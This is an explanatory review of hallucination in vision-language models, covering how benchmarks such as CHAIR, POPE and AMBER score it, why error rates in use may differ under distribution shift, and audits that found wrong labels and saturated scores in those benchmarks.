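# Hallucination in Vision-Language Models: Benchmark Scores and Real-World Conditions

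## What hallucination in vision-language models is and how standard benchmarks score it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can photograph a shelf and ask what is on it, or upload a scanned form and ask for the total. Researchers also call these models large vision-language models or multimodal large language models. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and virtual assistants among their uses.

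A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something as visible in an image that the image contradicts or does not support. Researchers mostly measure hallucination on clean benchmarks, which pair neutral questions with sharp, well-framed photographs, usually from public collections. People also send models blurred snapshots, cropped screenshots and creased receipts, so the published rates may be too low for everyday use. Whether they are depends on how the models produce an answer and on what exactly the benchmarks count.

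### From image to answer

A vision-language model has three main parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The vision encoder typically cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Many encoders come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. The connector then converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Some connectors are only a layer or two of a neural network, while others, such as the Q-Former, are more elaborate. The language model, the same kind that runs text chatbots, writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

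Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, write this last step as a formula:

y_t ~ p(y_t | v, q, y_<t)

Here v is the visual information, q is the question, y_<t is the text written so far, and y_t is the next token. Two of the three inputs, q and y_<t, are text, so the model can continue fluently and plausibly even when v contributes very little.

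Errors can enter at any of these stages. The encoder may lose detail because it takes in images at low resolution. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, uses 224 × 224 pixels, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 uses 336 × 336. CLIP's training also favours the main objects in a scene over the background, the number of objects and their positions. A very simple connector may match image vectors to word vectors badly.

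The language model also contributes to hallucination through its language prior, which is what it would predict from text alone, without the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied earlier captioning models and found that when a caption mentioned a sink that was not in the image, the word "kitchen" often came just before it. Training data influences this prior. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined four models trained largely on data from MSCOCO (COCO for short), a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. About half of the objects the models hallucinated were among the ten most common in COCO.

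A model can answer wrongly even when its encoder has picked up the relevant detail. In *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's internal states just before it wrongly answered that an image contained a motorcycle. The states at the image and question positions still yielded the correct word, "bus", but that information did not reach the answer. A sharper photograph might not have helped in a case like this, which is a first reason to doubt that image quality explains every hallucination.

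### Three types of hallucination, and three things that are not hallucinations

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a chair and a table. On the table, a red cup stands to the left of a bowl with a banana in it, which makes eight kinds of object in all. A model describes the picture: "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink. On the table, a blue cup stands to the right of a bowl, and a knife lies beside them."

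An object hallucination reports something that is not in the image, such as the knife here. An attribute hallucination gives a real object the wrong colour, number, shape, text or state, such as the wrong colour for the red cup here. A relation hallucination gives the wrong position or interaction for objects that are both present, as when the model swaps the positions of the cup and the bowl. Some researchers now classify hallucinations differently. For instance, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) give misread text and miscounting their own categories in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*

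The description also leaves out the chair and the banana, but these are missed objects rather than hallucinations. Rohrbach and colleagues reason that a caption is a summary and need not mention everything. Mickus and colleagues likewise judge whether a statement is true of the image, not whether it is complete.

If the model had added that bananas grow underground, it would have made a factual error about the world that has nothing to do with the photograph. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unfaithfulness to the image from factual error but counts both as hallucination. Some of its examples fit both categories. One model mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, and another called the lungs in an X-ray healthy when they showed COVID-19. The survey classes both as factual errors, but both also contradict the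 image for anyone who knows enough to read it, so they are hallucinations under the definition used above.

An abstention is a statement that the image does not allow an answer, for example because the label on the oven is too small to read. It is often the best answer available. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark factual claims that the image cannot confirm as hallucinations, but not hedges such as "it looks like". Under that rule, "The banana is organic" would be marked. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) similarly distinguishes intrinsic object hallucinations, which the image rules out, from extrinsic ones, which the image cannot verify.

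### CHAIR and coverage

The oldest of the standard measures is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

A program finds the nouns in a caption that match a list of 80 COCO objects and their synonyms ("player" counts as "person"). It then checks each one against the labels for that photograph and against captions people wrote for it. Both checks are needed. COCO has a label for dining tables, for example, but people also say "table" for a coffee table. Without the human captions, the program would count that correct word as a hallucination.

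The kitchen description mentions seven objects from the list: refrigerator, oven, sink, table, cup, bowl and knife. One of them is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 1/7, or 14%. CHAIR_s is the share of captions with at least one invented object, so it is 100% for this single caption and would be 30% if three captions out of ten had one. The blue cup and the swapped positions don't affect either score, because CHAIR measures only whether objects exist. An invented kettle wouldn't affect them either, since kettles are not among the 80 objects on the list.

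Coverage asks the opposite question, how much of the scene the description includes:

Coverage = present objects mentioned ÷ all objects present

The model named six of the eight objects in the kitchen, so its coverage is 75%. A model that wrote only "A kitchen with a refrigerator" would get a perfect CHAIR score of zero, but its coverage would be only 12.5%.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for reducing hallucination on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT, one of the three, the share of captions with an invented object had a correlation of 0.73 with coverage, the share of real objects named. Two methods reduced hallucination without losing coverage, but others improved their scores partly by mentioning less. A CHAIR figure is therefore hard to interpret without a coverage figure.

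The wording of the request also affects the score. LLaVA's CHAIR_s was 32.7% when Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", with the average caption growing from 64 to 91 words. Such a large difference between two requests that mean nearly the same thing led them to propose a different kind of test.

### POPE

The Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?" instead of captions. Li and colleagues wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

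The absent objects were chosen in three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, which for a picture of a kitchen might be a giraffe. Popular sampling picks the absent objects that appear most often in the whole collection. Adversarial sampling picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, which for a kitchen could be a knife, a spoon and a microwave.

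Say the model answers "yes" for the bowl, the sink and the chair, which is right, and "yes" for the knife, which is wrong. It correctly answers "no" for the spoon and the microwave. The measures are then:

Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions = 5/6 = 83%

False-positive rate = "yes" answers about absent objects ÷ questions about absent objects = 1/3 = 33%

Share of "yes" = "yes" answers ÷ all questions = 4/6 = 67%

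The false-positive rate measures hallucination, whereas accuracy also counts missed objects, so a "no" about the sink would lower accuracy as much as a "yes" about the knife. Li and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Half the questions are about present objects, so the rate equals twice the share of "yes" answers, minus recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). The results for InstructBLIP, the best model in their comparison, are as follows.

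| How the absent objects were chosen | Accuracy | Recall | Share of "yes" | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

The photographs and the model are the same in every row. The false-positive rate nearly triples because the questions name more plausible objects.

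The share of "yes" answers shows which models hardly use the image. Another model in the comparison, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to nearly every question and so scored 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7. F1, which Li and colleagues treat as their main measure, combines recall with precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right).

The evidence that POPE is stable deserves some caution for the same reason. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the questions. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions under the standard wording, and a model that always says "yes" scores 66.7, so the score had little room to move. A comparison with MiniGPT-4's captions is more convincing. Of the 1,445 objects about which the model answered "no", only 5 appeared in its own captions, which suggests that the yes/no answers reflect what a model would write unprompted.

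### AMBER

CHAIR and POPE cover only objects. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds attributes and relations, and combines captions with yes/no questions. It has 1,004 photographs, annotations for 337 kinds of object, and 14,216 questions. More than half of the questions are about attributes, for example "Is the cup blue in this image?"

AMBER's relation questions are narrower, covering only whether two objects are in direct contact. In the kitchen photograph, the cup and the bowl do not touch, so the correct answer is "no" whichever side the cup is on, and AMBER would not detect the swapped positions.

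For captions, AMBER reports its own version of CHAIR together with coverage. It adds Hal, the share of responses with any hallucinated object, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed beforehand as likely hallucinations. If they had listed the knife, the kitchen caption would have a Cog of 1/7. One number is not enough, because these measures can rank models differently. In AMBER's results, OpenAI's GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than the open model Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). Its coverage was also higher (67% against 49%), and descriptions that name more things have more chances to contain at least one mistake.

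Scores with the same name are not always comparable. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) warns against equating AMBER's CHAIR with the COCO version, because their object vocabularies differ. F1 also differs between benchmarks. AMBER computes it for the questions whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of zero.

### Use in 2026

All three tests are still standard in research on reducing hallucination. In March 2026 Suo and colleagues used only CHAIR, POPE and AMBER to evaluate their method. Hu and colleagues used the same three in November, alongside the broader test MME, and described them as widely used. Researchers have also used them on newer model designs. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) applies them to models that reason at length before answering, and *VIGOR* (2026) applies them to models that generate text by diffusion, filling in blocks of text instead of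 writing strictly left to right.

Some studies have changed the tests slightly. *RVSD* (2026) runs POPE on two other image collections as well as COCO, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a corrected set of COCO labels because some of the originals were wrong or ambiguous. POPE does not let models abstain, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) adds an "unknown" option. These are all academic studies, mostly of open models with around 7 billion parameters, and they do not show how companies test their commercial systems.

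### What the tests hold fixed, and what changes in use

These benchmarks test models under controlled conditions. Wang and colleagues, for example, picked images by hand for clear content and well-defined objects, and discarded those that were too hard to annotate. The objects come from a known list, so a program can score the answers. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. Each item consists of one image and one request, with no earlier conversation. These controls make scores easy to produce and let researchers compare models, but they also remove variation that occurs in use. A difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

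One kind of shift is in image quality, as when the kitchen photograph is dark, or blurred because the user's hand moved. Liu and colleagues say that unclear or distorted images can increase the influence of the language prior, and Suo and colleagues use this effect to produce hallucinations for training data by adding noise to images. The effect is not always large. When Wang and colleagues reduced AMBER's images to a quarter of their resolution, the combined scores of four models fell by at most 0.6 points out of 100. That result may make the models look more robust than they are, since LLaVA-1.5 shrinks large photographs anyway.

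The frequency of questions and objects can also change. Someone searching for lost keys sends many pictures without keys in them, so the balance between present and absent objects is very different from POPE's. This changes the overall error rate even if the model behaves the same. Objects can also appear in unusual combinations. Rohrbach and colleagues found that a captioning model called TopDown hallucinated in 8.4% of captions on the usual COCO test, 11.3% when the test photographs paired objects in new ways, and 12.1% when they included objects that were missing from training. The model was retrained for each test, so the three figures don't come from exactly the same model.

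A third shift is to an unfamiliar image domain. Chest X-rays, thermal images and engineering drawings can be sharp and still look unlike anything in a collection of everyday photographs.

### The claim to be tested

The claim that clean benchmarks underestimate hallucination means that a given model's deployment rate (the share of its answers in actual use that contain a hallucination) is higher than its rate on a clean benchmark. The two rates can be compared only if they are in the same unit. The kitchen photograph gave hallucination rates of 14% of mentioned objects, 100% of captions and 33% of questions about absent objects, and comparing these figures with one another would not test the claim.

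A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model is hallucinating more. Suppose the kitchen photograph is so dark that the model answers "no" to all six POPE questions. Accuracy drops from 83% to 50%, but the false-positive rate also drops, from 33% to zero, because the model misses the objects that are present and no longer reports any that are absent. If it abstained instead, it would also lose marks without hallucinating.

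The most direct evidence against the claim would come from a paired test, in which a model answers the same question about a clean and an altered version of one image. If false positives did not rise on the altered versions, the claim would fail for that kind of alteration, though it might still hold for others. The claim could also fail because a benchmark is harder than ordinary use. InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" to 45% of the adversarial questions about absent objects and to 16% of the random ones. If users who ask about absent things mostly name unlikely ones, the adversarial score overstates how often they will get a false "yes".

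## Theoretical reasons why rates in use can differ from benchmark rates

A model can hallucinate more in use than on a benchmark because users send a different mix of images and questions, which can raise the average rate even if the rate for each kind of input stays the same. It can also hallucinate more because a poor image gives the language prior more influence over the answer. This second effect depends on how the models work, and researchers have studied it by adding noise to images and by intervening in the models' internal computations.

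### The mix of conditions

Suppose every request to a model falls under exactly one condition, such as "sharp photograph, neutral question" or "blurred photograph, neutral question". The deployment rate H is then a weighted average:

H = Σ w_s × h_s

Here w_s is the share of requests under condition s, and h_s is the model's hallucination rate under that condition. The shares add up to 1, so subtracting the clean rate gives the gap between use and the clean benchmark:

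H − h_clean = Σ w_s × (h_s − h_clean)

The amount each condition adds to the overall hallucination rate is its frequency multiplied by how much it raises the rate when it occurs. A condition therefore adds almost nothing if it doubles the rate but almost never occurs, and nothing if it affects half of all requests but leaves the rate unchanged.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHALE*, measured how often 21 models gave wrong answers to questions about computer-generated images, with and without alterations. The table combines four of their average error rates with invented shares of requests.

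| Condition | Error rate | Invented share of requests | Points added to the clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, neutral question | 15.1% | 80% | 0 |
| Corrupted image (noise, blur or compression) | 15.5% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Distracting text in the image | 40.0% | 5% | 1.24 |
| Misleading sentence in the prompt | 49.0% | 5% | 1.70 |

The overall error rate is 18.1%, three points above the clean rate. Nearly all of the rise comes from the two text conditions, which make up a tenth of the requests. Corrupted images make up another tenth but add almost nothing. Even if every image were corrupted, the rate would be only 15.5%. These figures count all wrong answers, including missed objects, not just hallucinations.

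The gap also depends on the model. With the same invented shares, the error rate rises from 16.2% to 20.2% for the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, and from 6.5% to 7.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Gemini made slightly fewer errors on corrupted images than on clean ones, so the corrupted images offset part of its increase.

Conditions can occur together, and their effects do not always add up. Distracting text in the image raised the average error rate by 24.9 points, and a misleading sentence raised it by 33.9 points. Adding both increases to the clean rate gives 73.9%, but Yan and colleagues measured 63.1% when the two occurred together. The formula therefore needs a separate share and error rate for each combination of conditions.

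Rates in use can also be lower than benchmark rates. On POPE, InstructBLIP wrongly answered "yes" to 16.5% of the random questions about absent objects and 44.6% of the adversarial ones. If 90% of users' questions about absent objects resembled the random ones and 10% resembled the adversarial ones, the rate in use would be 19.3%, less than half the adversarial score.

### How often the object is present

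The table shows how much the balance between present and absent objects matters if users ask 1,000 questions of a model that answers "yes" for 90% of present objects and 8% of absent ones.

| Share of queried objects that are present | Correct "yes" answers | False "yes" answers | "Yes" answers that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in POPE | 450 | 40 | 92% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 45 | 76 | 37% | 91.9% |

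In the second row, most "yes" answers are wrong because 950 of the 1,000 questions are about absent objects. Even a low false-positive rate then produces more false "yes" answers than there are objects to find. The person looking for lost keys and an inspector checking for a rare defect are both in this position.

The share of all answers that contain a hallucination nearly doubles, from 4.0% to 7.6%, but accuracy rises slightly because the model is right about most of the many absent objects. If 95% of the queried objects were present instead, only 0.4% of answers would be false "yes" answers. So a benchmark with equal numbers of present and absent objects can underestimate or overestimate the deployment rate, depending on what people ask about.

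### Weak image evidence and the language prior

The arithmetic takes the error rate under each condition as given. To explain why a poor image might raise that rate, researchers usually point to the language prior. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, express the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | image, text) = P(image | answer, text) × P(answer | text) ÷ (the same product summed over all possible answers)

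P(answer | text) is the language prior, and P(image | answer, text) is the image evidence, or how well the image fits each possible answer. The models do not multiply these two terms as a separate step, but the product is a useful description of how the prior and the evidence combine.

A model asked the colour of a black banana in a photograph, with "yellow" and "black" as the only possible answers, might give "yellow" a probability of 90% from the question alone, or odds of 9 to 1. If a sharp photograph fits "black" 50 times as well as "yellow", the odds become 50 to 9 in favour of "black", a probability of 85%, and the model answers correctly. If blur reduces that factor from 50 to 3, the probability of "black" is only 25% and the model answers "yellow". If the photograph provides no usable evidence, the factor is 1 and the probability of "yellow" stays at its prior value of 90%.

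The blur causes an error here because the banana is an unusual colour. Most bananas are yellow, so the prior usually gives the right answer even when the photograph is poor. Weak evidence therefore causes errors mainly where the prior is wrong. If the prior favours "no", as with the darkened kitchen photograph, a poor image leads to missed objects instead of hallucinations.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that transcribe documents (CER is the character error rate). It points out that the usual benchmarks consist mostly of clean scans in modern language, so a good score may partly reflect skill at predicting likely words. On badly degraded historical documents, relying on likely words can cause errors.

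The prior also depends on the user's prompt. If the prompt refers to "the yellow banana", the odds for "yellow" might rise from 9:1 to 99:1. Even the sharp photograph, which favors "black" by a factor of 50, then raises the probability of "black" to only 34%. This may help explain why misleading sentences did far more damage than image corruption in the SHALE figures. Corruption often leaves enough evidence to outweigh the prior, whereas a misleading sentence strengthens the prior.

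*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, reports a counting experiment that fits this account. The prompts overstated the number of objects in a picture, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when the picture showed three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly followed the prompt as the number of objects grew. Objects are harder to count exactly in a crowded picture, so the picture probably provides weaker evidence against the prompt.

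Jiao and colleagues argue that image evidence can also weaken inside the model, even when the photograph is sharp. Attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next token, and they found that some of it goes to the same image regions whatever the question is. They derive that when this fixed part outweighs the part that depends on the question, the output approaches the language prior. However, the derivation assumes that the image evidence stops distinguishing between answers as this happens, so it already assumes much of its conclusion.

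### Adding noise to expose the prior

If models rely more on their priors when visual evidence is weak, adding noise to an image should move their answers towards those priors. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* by adding random noise in small steps. For an image of a black banana among other fruit, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the models came to favour "yellow" and "green". With distorted COCO photographs, the models also tended to hallucinate objects that are common in that collection or often appear beside the objects in the picture.

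They turned this effect into a method for reducing hallucination, called visual contrastive decoding. The model processes the original image v and a noised copy v′, and the method compares the resulting scores for each possible next token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with v − α × score with v′

A larger α gives more weight to the difference between the two images' scores, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose "yellow" scores 2.0 and "black" scores 1.8 with the original image, so the model would output "yellow". With the noised copy, "yellow" still scores 2.0 but "black" drops to 0.5. The new scores are 2.0 for "yellow" and 3.1 for "black", which now ranks first because its score depended on the image. A second rule discards any token whose original probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's, to keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words.

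The method raised POPE accuracy for all three models that Leng and colleagues tested, but it may not have reduced hallucination in all three. The table gives their results for adversarial questions about COCO photographs, with the false-positive rate calculated as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Recall, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
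| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3% → 84.3% | 72.6% → 82.1% | 8.1% → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 75.8% → 79.6% | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.3% → 20.3% |

InstructBLIP gave fewer false "yes" answers with the method. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL gave more, and their accuracy improved only because they also found many more of the objects that were present. Noise may have made these two models more likely to answer "no", so that subtracting its effect produced more "yes" answers, both correct and false. In that case, noise would have made some models miss objects and others hallucinate them.

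LLaVA-1.5's POPE performance also fell as the noise increased. Leng and colleagues conclude that hallucination got worse, but missed objects could also explain the drop.

Other researchers have criticised the use of noise itself. *Beyond Blind Noising* argues that noise destroys useful visual information as well as triggering hallucinations, so the subtraction can remove correct content. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding by Perturbation*, object that noised images no longer resemble natural ones, so a model may behave differently on them. They vary the prompt's wording instead of the image. In one of their examples, a small change in wording moved the model's attention from a pair of glasses to a red hoodie, and the model answered "red".

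Removing the image shows the prior more directly. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5's output for an image and a question with its language model's output for the question alone. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. On POPE's random COCO questions, the divergence averaged 0.46 for answers they classed as hallucinated and 1.20 for the rest, so the image had changed the output less when the answer was wrong. They also showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with only six dwarfs, and it gave the number as "seven" with or without the picture.

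All of those POPE photographs were clean, so a benchmark of clean images already includes some of the errors that the prior causes. Poor images raise the hallucination rate in deployment only if they cause errors beyond these.

### Where in the model the errors arise

Blur and noise should matter most when the vision encoder loses a detail, and less when the language model fails to use one that the encoder has kept. Activation patching is a way of telling the two cases apart, by copying internal values (activations) from one run of a model into another. It has three steps:

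1. Run the model on the original image and store its activations.
2. Run it on a damaged version of the image and record the wrong answer.
3. Run it on the damaged version again, but replace the activations of one component with the stored ones.

If the third run gives the right answer, the replaced component carries information that helps determine the answer. Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) does both for images that conflict with the model's prior, such as a picture of a blue strawberry, and measures how often a transplanted activation changes the answer from "red" to "blue" or from "blue" to "red".

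In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) built 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images and tested whether models reported information that was missing or illegible. Every model did, and more often with numbers than with other text. The language prior helps little with numbers, since the words around an illegible total give little indication of what it should be. Activation patching strongly linked the hallucinations to errors in the vision encoder, which text generation could then amplify.

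Part of that result follows from the experiment's design. The two images in a pair differ only in their damage, so any difference between the runs must enter through the encoder, and restoring the encoder's entire output would always restore the original answer. The amplification is more informative because it means the language model can turn a small error in reading the image into a larger error in the answer.

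Once the encoder has lost a detail, later steps cannot recover it from the image. Information theory has a general rule to this effect, the data-processing inequality, and *MIRL* (2026) uses it as an analogy for models that first describe an image and then reason about the description:

I(answer; image | question) ≤ I(description; image | question)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Under this inequality, the answer cannot contain more information about the image than the description does. If the description leaves out an illegible total, a model reasoning from the description alone can only guess the total or abstain, and the inequality does not determine which. The inequality is only an analogy here, because the model can normally still draw on the image vectors while it writes the answer.

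The evidence about the source of errors on intact images is mixed. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to five models and identified one pathway that supports correct answers about objects and another that drives hallucinations. The motorcycle example in the previous section also suggests that the failure occurred after the encoder, since the model's internal states still contained the word "bus".

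Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that the encoder is rarely the source of the error. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and used its CLIP encoder alone to judge whether the object was present. CLIP was right 83% of the time. However, the precision and recall they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions. Most of the errors were therefore missed objects, and always answering "present" would have scored almost as well as CLIP did. The same figures imply that CLIP was wrong about 85% of the time when the object was absent. The experiment therefore does not rule out the encoder as the source of the error when LLaVA-1.5 reports something that is not there.

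### Attention as a warning sign

In a long description, the model's own earlier words affect its later ones through the language prior. For example, writing "a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink" makes "knife" more likely later on. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to detect hallucinated objects, with a method called the Prelim Attention Score.

When a model names an object, it divides its attention among the image, the user's instruction, a marker at the start of the input and the words it has already written, in shares that add up to 1. The Prelim Attention Score is the share that goes to the words already written, averaged over the parallel attention units in the model's first layer. If "knife" had a score of 0.6 and "sink" a score of 0.2, "knife" would be more likely to be a hallucination by this measure. Calculating the score requires no extra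 run of the model, because the model already computes these attention values.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the Prelim Attention Score on descriptions of everyday photographs by LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The Prelim Attention Score averaged 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison, which uses attention to the image.

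They also tested the language-prior account more directly by replacing the photograph with many others and averaging the model's predictions. If "knife" is about as likely after the same text with other photographs, the original photograph contributed little to the choice of that word. The best version of this test had an average AUROC of 82.2%. This result supports the account without relying on attention, though the test requires many additional runs.

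Attention is an imperfect measure of what information a model uses. The score adds up attention over all the earlier words, and objects mentioned later have more words before them, so the score may partly reflect an object's position in the text. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and hallucinated objects received nearly identical image attention at one stage of processing in LLaVA-1.5, and extended the analysis to three more models.

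The detector's relevance to poor images is also still a hypothesis. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a noisy image may be one reason a model relies on its own text, but their main experiments use ordinary photographs. The team covers only object hallucinations in open-ended descriptions and leaves attributes, relations and direct questions to future work. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a news release from the laboratory, mentions medical images and engineering diagrams as possible future uses.

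### The size and direction of the effect

The most general theoretical result on distribution shift is an upper limit. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, start from a measure of how closely a model's answers relate to its inputs:

effective mutual information = I(input; model's answer) − I(input; correct answer)

The second term corrects for the fact that some subjects allow more varied answers than others. They then prove a limit on how far this measure can fall when the inputs change. In the simpler version of the theorem, the relationships between image, text and correct answer stay the same, and the limit is:

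loss ≤ Ĥ × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

D_image and D_text measure how far the new images and text differ from the training data. Ĥ is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer for any input. Δ reflects how far the overall distribution of the model's answers is from that of the correct answers, on both the old and new inputs. The limit grows as images or text become less familiar, and grows further when both change.

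Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on four LLaVA models. They created 34 artificial shifts by combining blurred or frosted images with misspelled or replaced words, and 27 natural shifts by combining less familiar images with questions in other languages. The correlation between the estimated loss and the theoretical limit was 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. Losses tended to be larger when inputs were less familiar, but the relationship was weaker for the natural shifts, which are closer to ordinary use.

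The theorem cannot predict a hallucination rate. It sets only an upper bound on the loss, so a given shift may cause no loss or even an improvement. It also measures relevance rather than hallucination, so a model that abstained on every blurred photograph would score poorly without hallucinating.

Noise can reduce hallucination if it is designed to. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) search for a small pattern of noise for each image. They make slight random changes to the image, observe how the model's responses change, and adjust the noise towards two goals. The model's answer to the question should agree with its response to the image alone, and its responses should differ from those it gives to a heavily noised copy, where the prior dominates. This improved the POPE results of all eight models they tested, raising accuracy by up to 2.81 points. The gains were largest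 on the adversarial questions.

Cameras do not produce this kind of noise, so the result does not suggest that grainy photographs reduce hallucination. It does show that altering a clean image does not always make hallucination worse. Yan and colleagues did the opposite and optimised noise to disrupt the image encoding. The average error rate rose to 18.4%, compared with 15.5% under ordinary corruption. The amount of change to an image is therefore a poor predictor of its effect.

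Theory cannot predict the size or direction of the effect in any particular case. Given the dark kitchen photograph, a model might add a knife, miss the sink or reply that it cannot tell, depending on how much detail survives, how strong its prior is and whether it has learned to abstain. A paired test is needed to find out which it does and how often.

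## Audits of the standard benchmarks

A paired test is only as reliable as the clean score it starts from. Several research teams have found defects in the clean benchmarks. Some make the measured hallucination rate too high, and others make it too low.

### Wrong labels

POPE takes its correct answers from the COCO labels, and some of those labels are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) pointed out a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck the questions for all 500 images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

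Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Most of the wrong ones involved a similar or related object, such as parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In the wrong ones, the original annotators had usually missed something small or partly hidden, such as a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

These errors bias the false-positive rate in opposite directions. POPE counts a correct report of the carrot as a false positive, which overstates the model's hallucination, and counts a hallucinated report of broccoli as correct, which understates it. The table shows how the corrections affect three of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, with false-positive rates calculated from their counts.

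| Model | False positives, random questions | False positives, popular and adversarial questions | Rank by average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% → 6.9% | 19.7% → 17.6% | 1st → 10th |
| Ovis2-4B | 1.6% → 3.0% | 7.8% → 6.7% | 3rd → 1st |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.8% | 12th → 2nd |

The corrections changed the answer to about 140 questions from "yes" to "no". Many of these questions are about absent objects that are easy to confuse with something in the picture. The models had made few other mistakes on the random questions, so the added "no" questions roughly doubled their false-positive rate on that set. The popular and adversarial sets gained the same look-alike questions, but they also lost many "no" labels that were wrong or ambiguous, because common objects are more likely to be somewhere in the picture. Across the three sets combined, these models' false-positive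 rates fell by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

Wrong labels barely affect POPE's overall hallucination rate but greatly change its model rankings. Under the old labels, cautious models lost points for correct answers, such as denying that parsley was broccoli. With the new labels, InternVL2.5-78B's recall rose from 83% to 93%, which explains most of its climb in the rankings.

### Saturated scores

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. InternVL2.5-78B gave only 12 false "yes" answers to POPE's 1,500 random questions under the original labels. About five of the "no" labels in that set were wrong, so differences of a few answers between good models mean little. Correcting the labels does not fix the saturation. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right.

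A low hallucination rate on a saturated test is accurate for that test's questions, but it understates hallucination on harder ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. It has 452 pairs of images, each with one intact image and one with an essential part of the pictured object edited out. Nine deployed models answered 94.2–99.8% of the questions about the intact images correctly, but on the edited images they reported the missing part as visible 20.6–57.1% of the time. Even the lowest of these rates is far above the best models' rates on POPE. Human annotators answered correctly for 97.6% of the edited images, so people could see the edits.

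These rates do not estimate how often models hallucinate on ordinary photographs either, because objects in such photographs rarely lack an essential part. They show that a model can score nearly perfectly on intact images and still hallucinate often when an image contradicts the model's learned associations.

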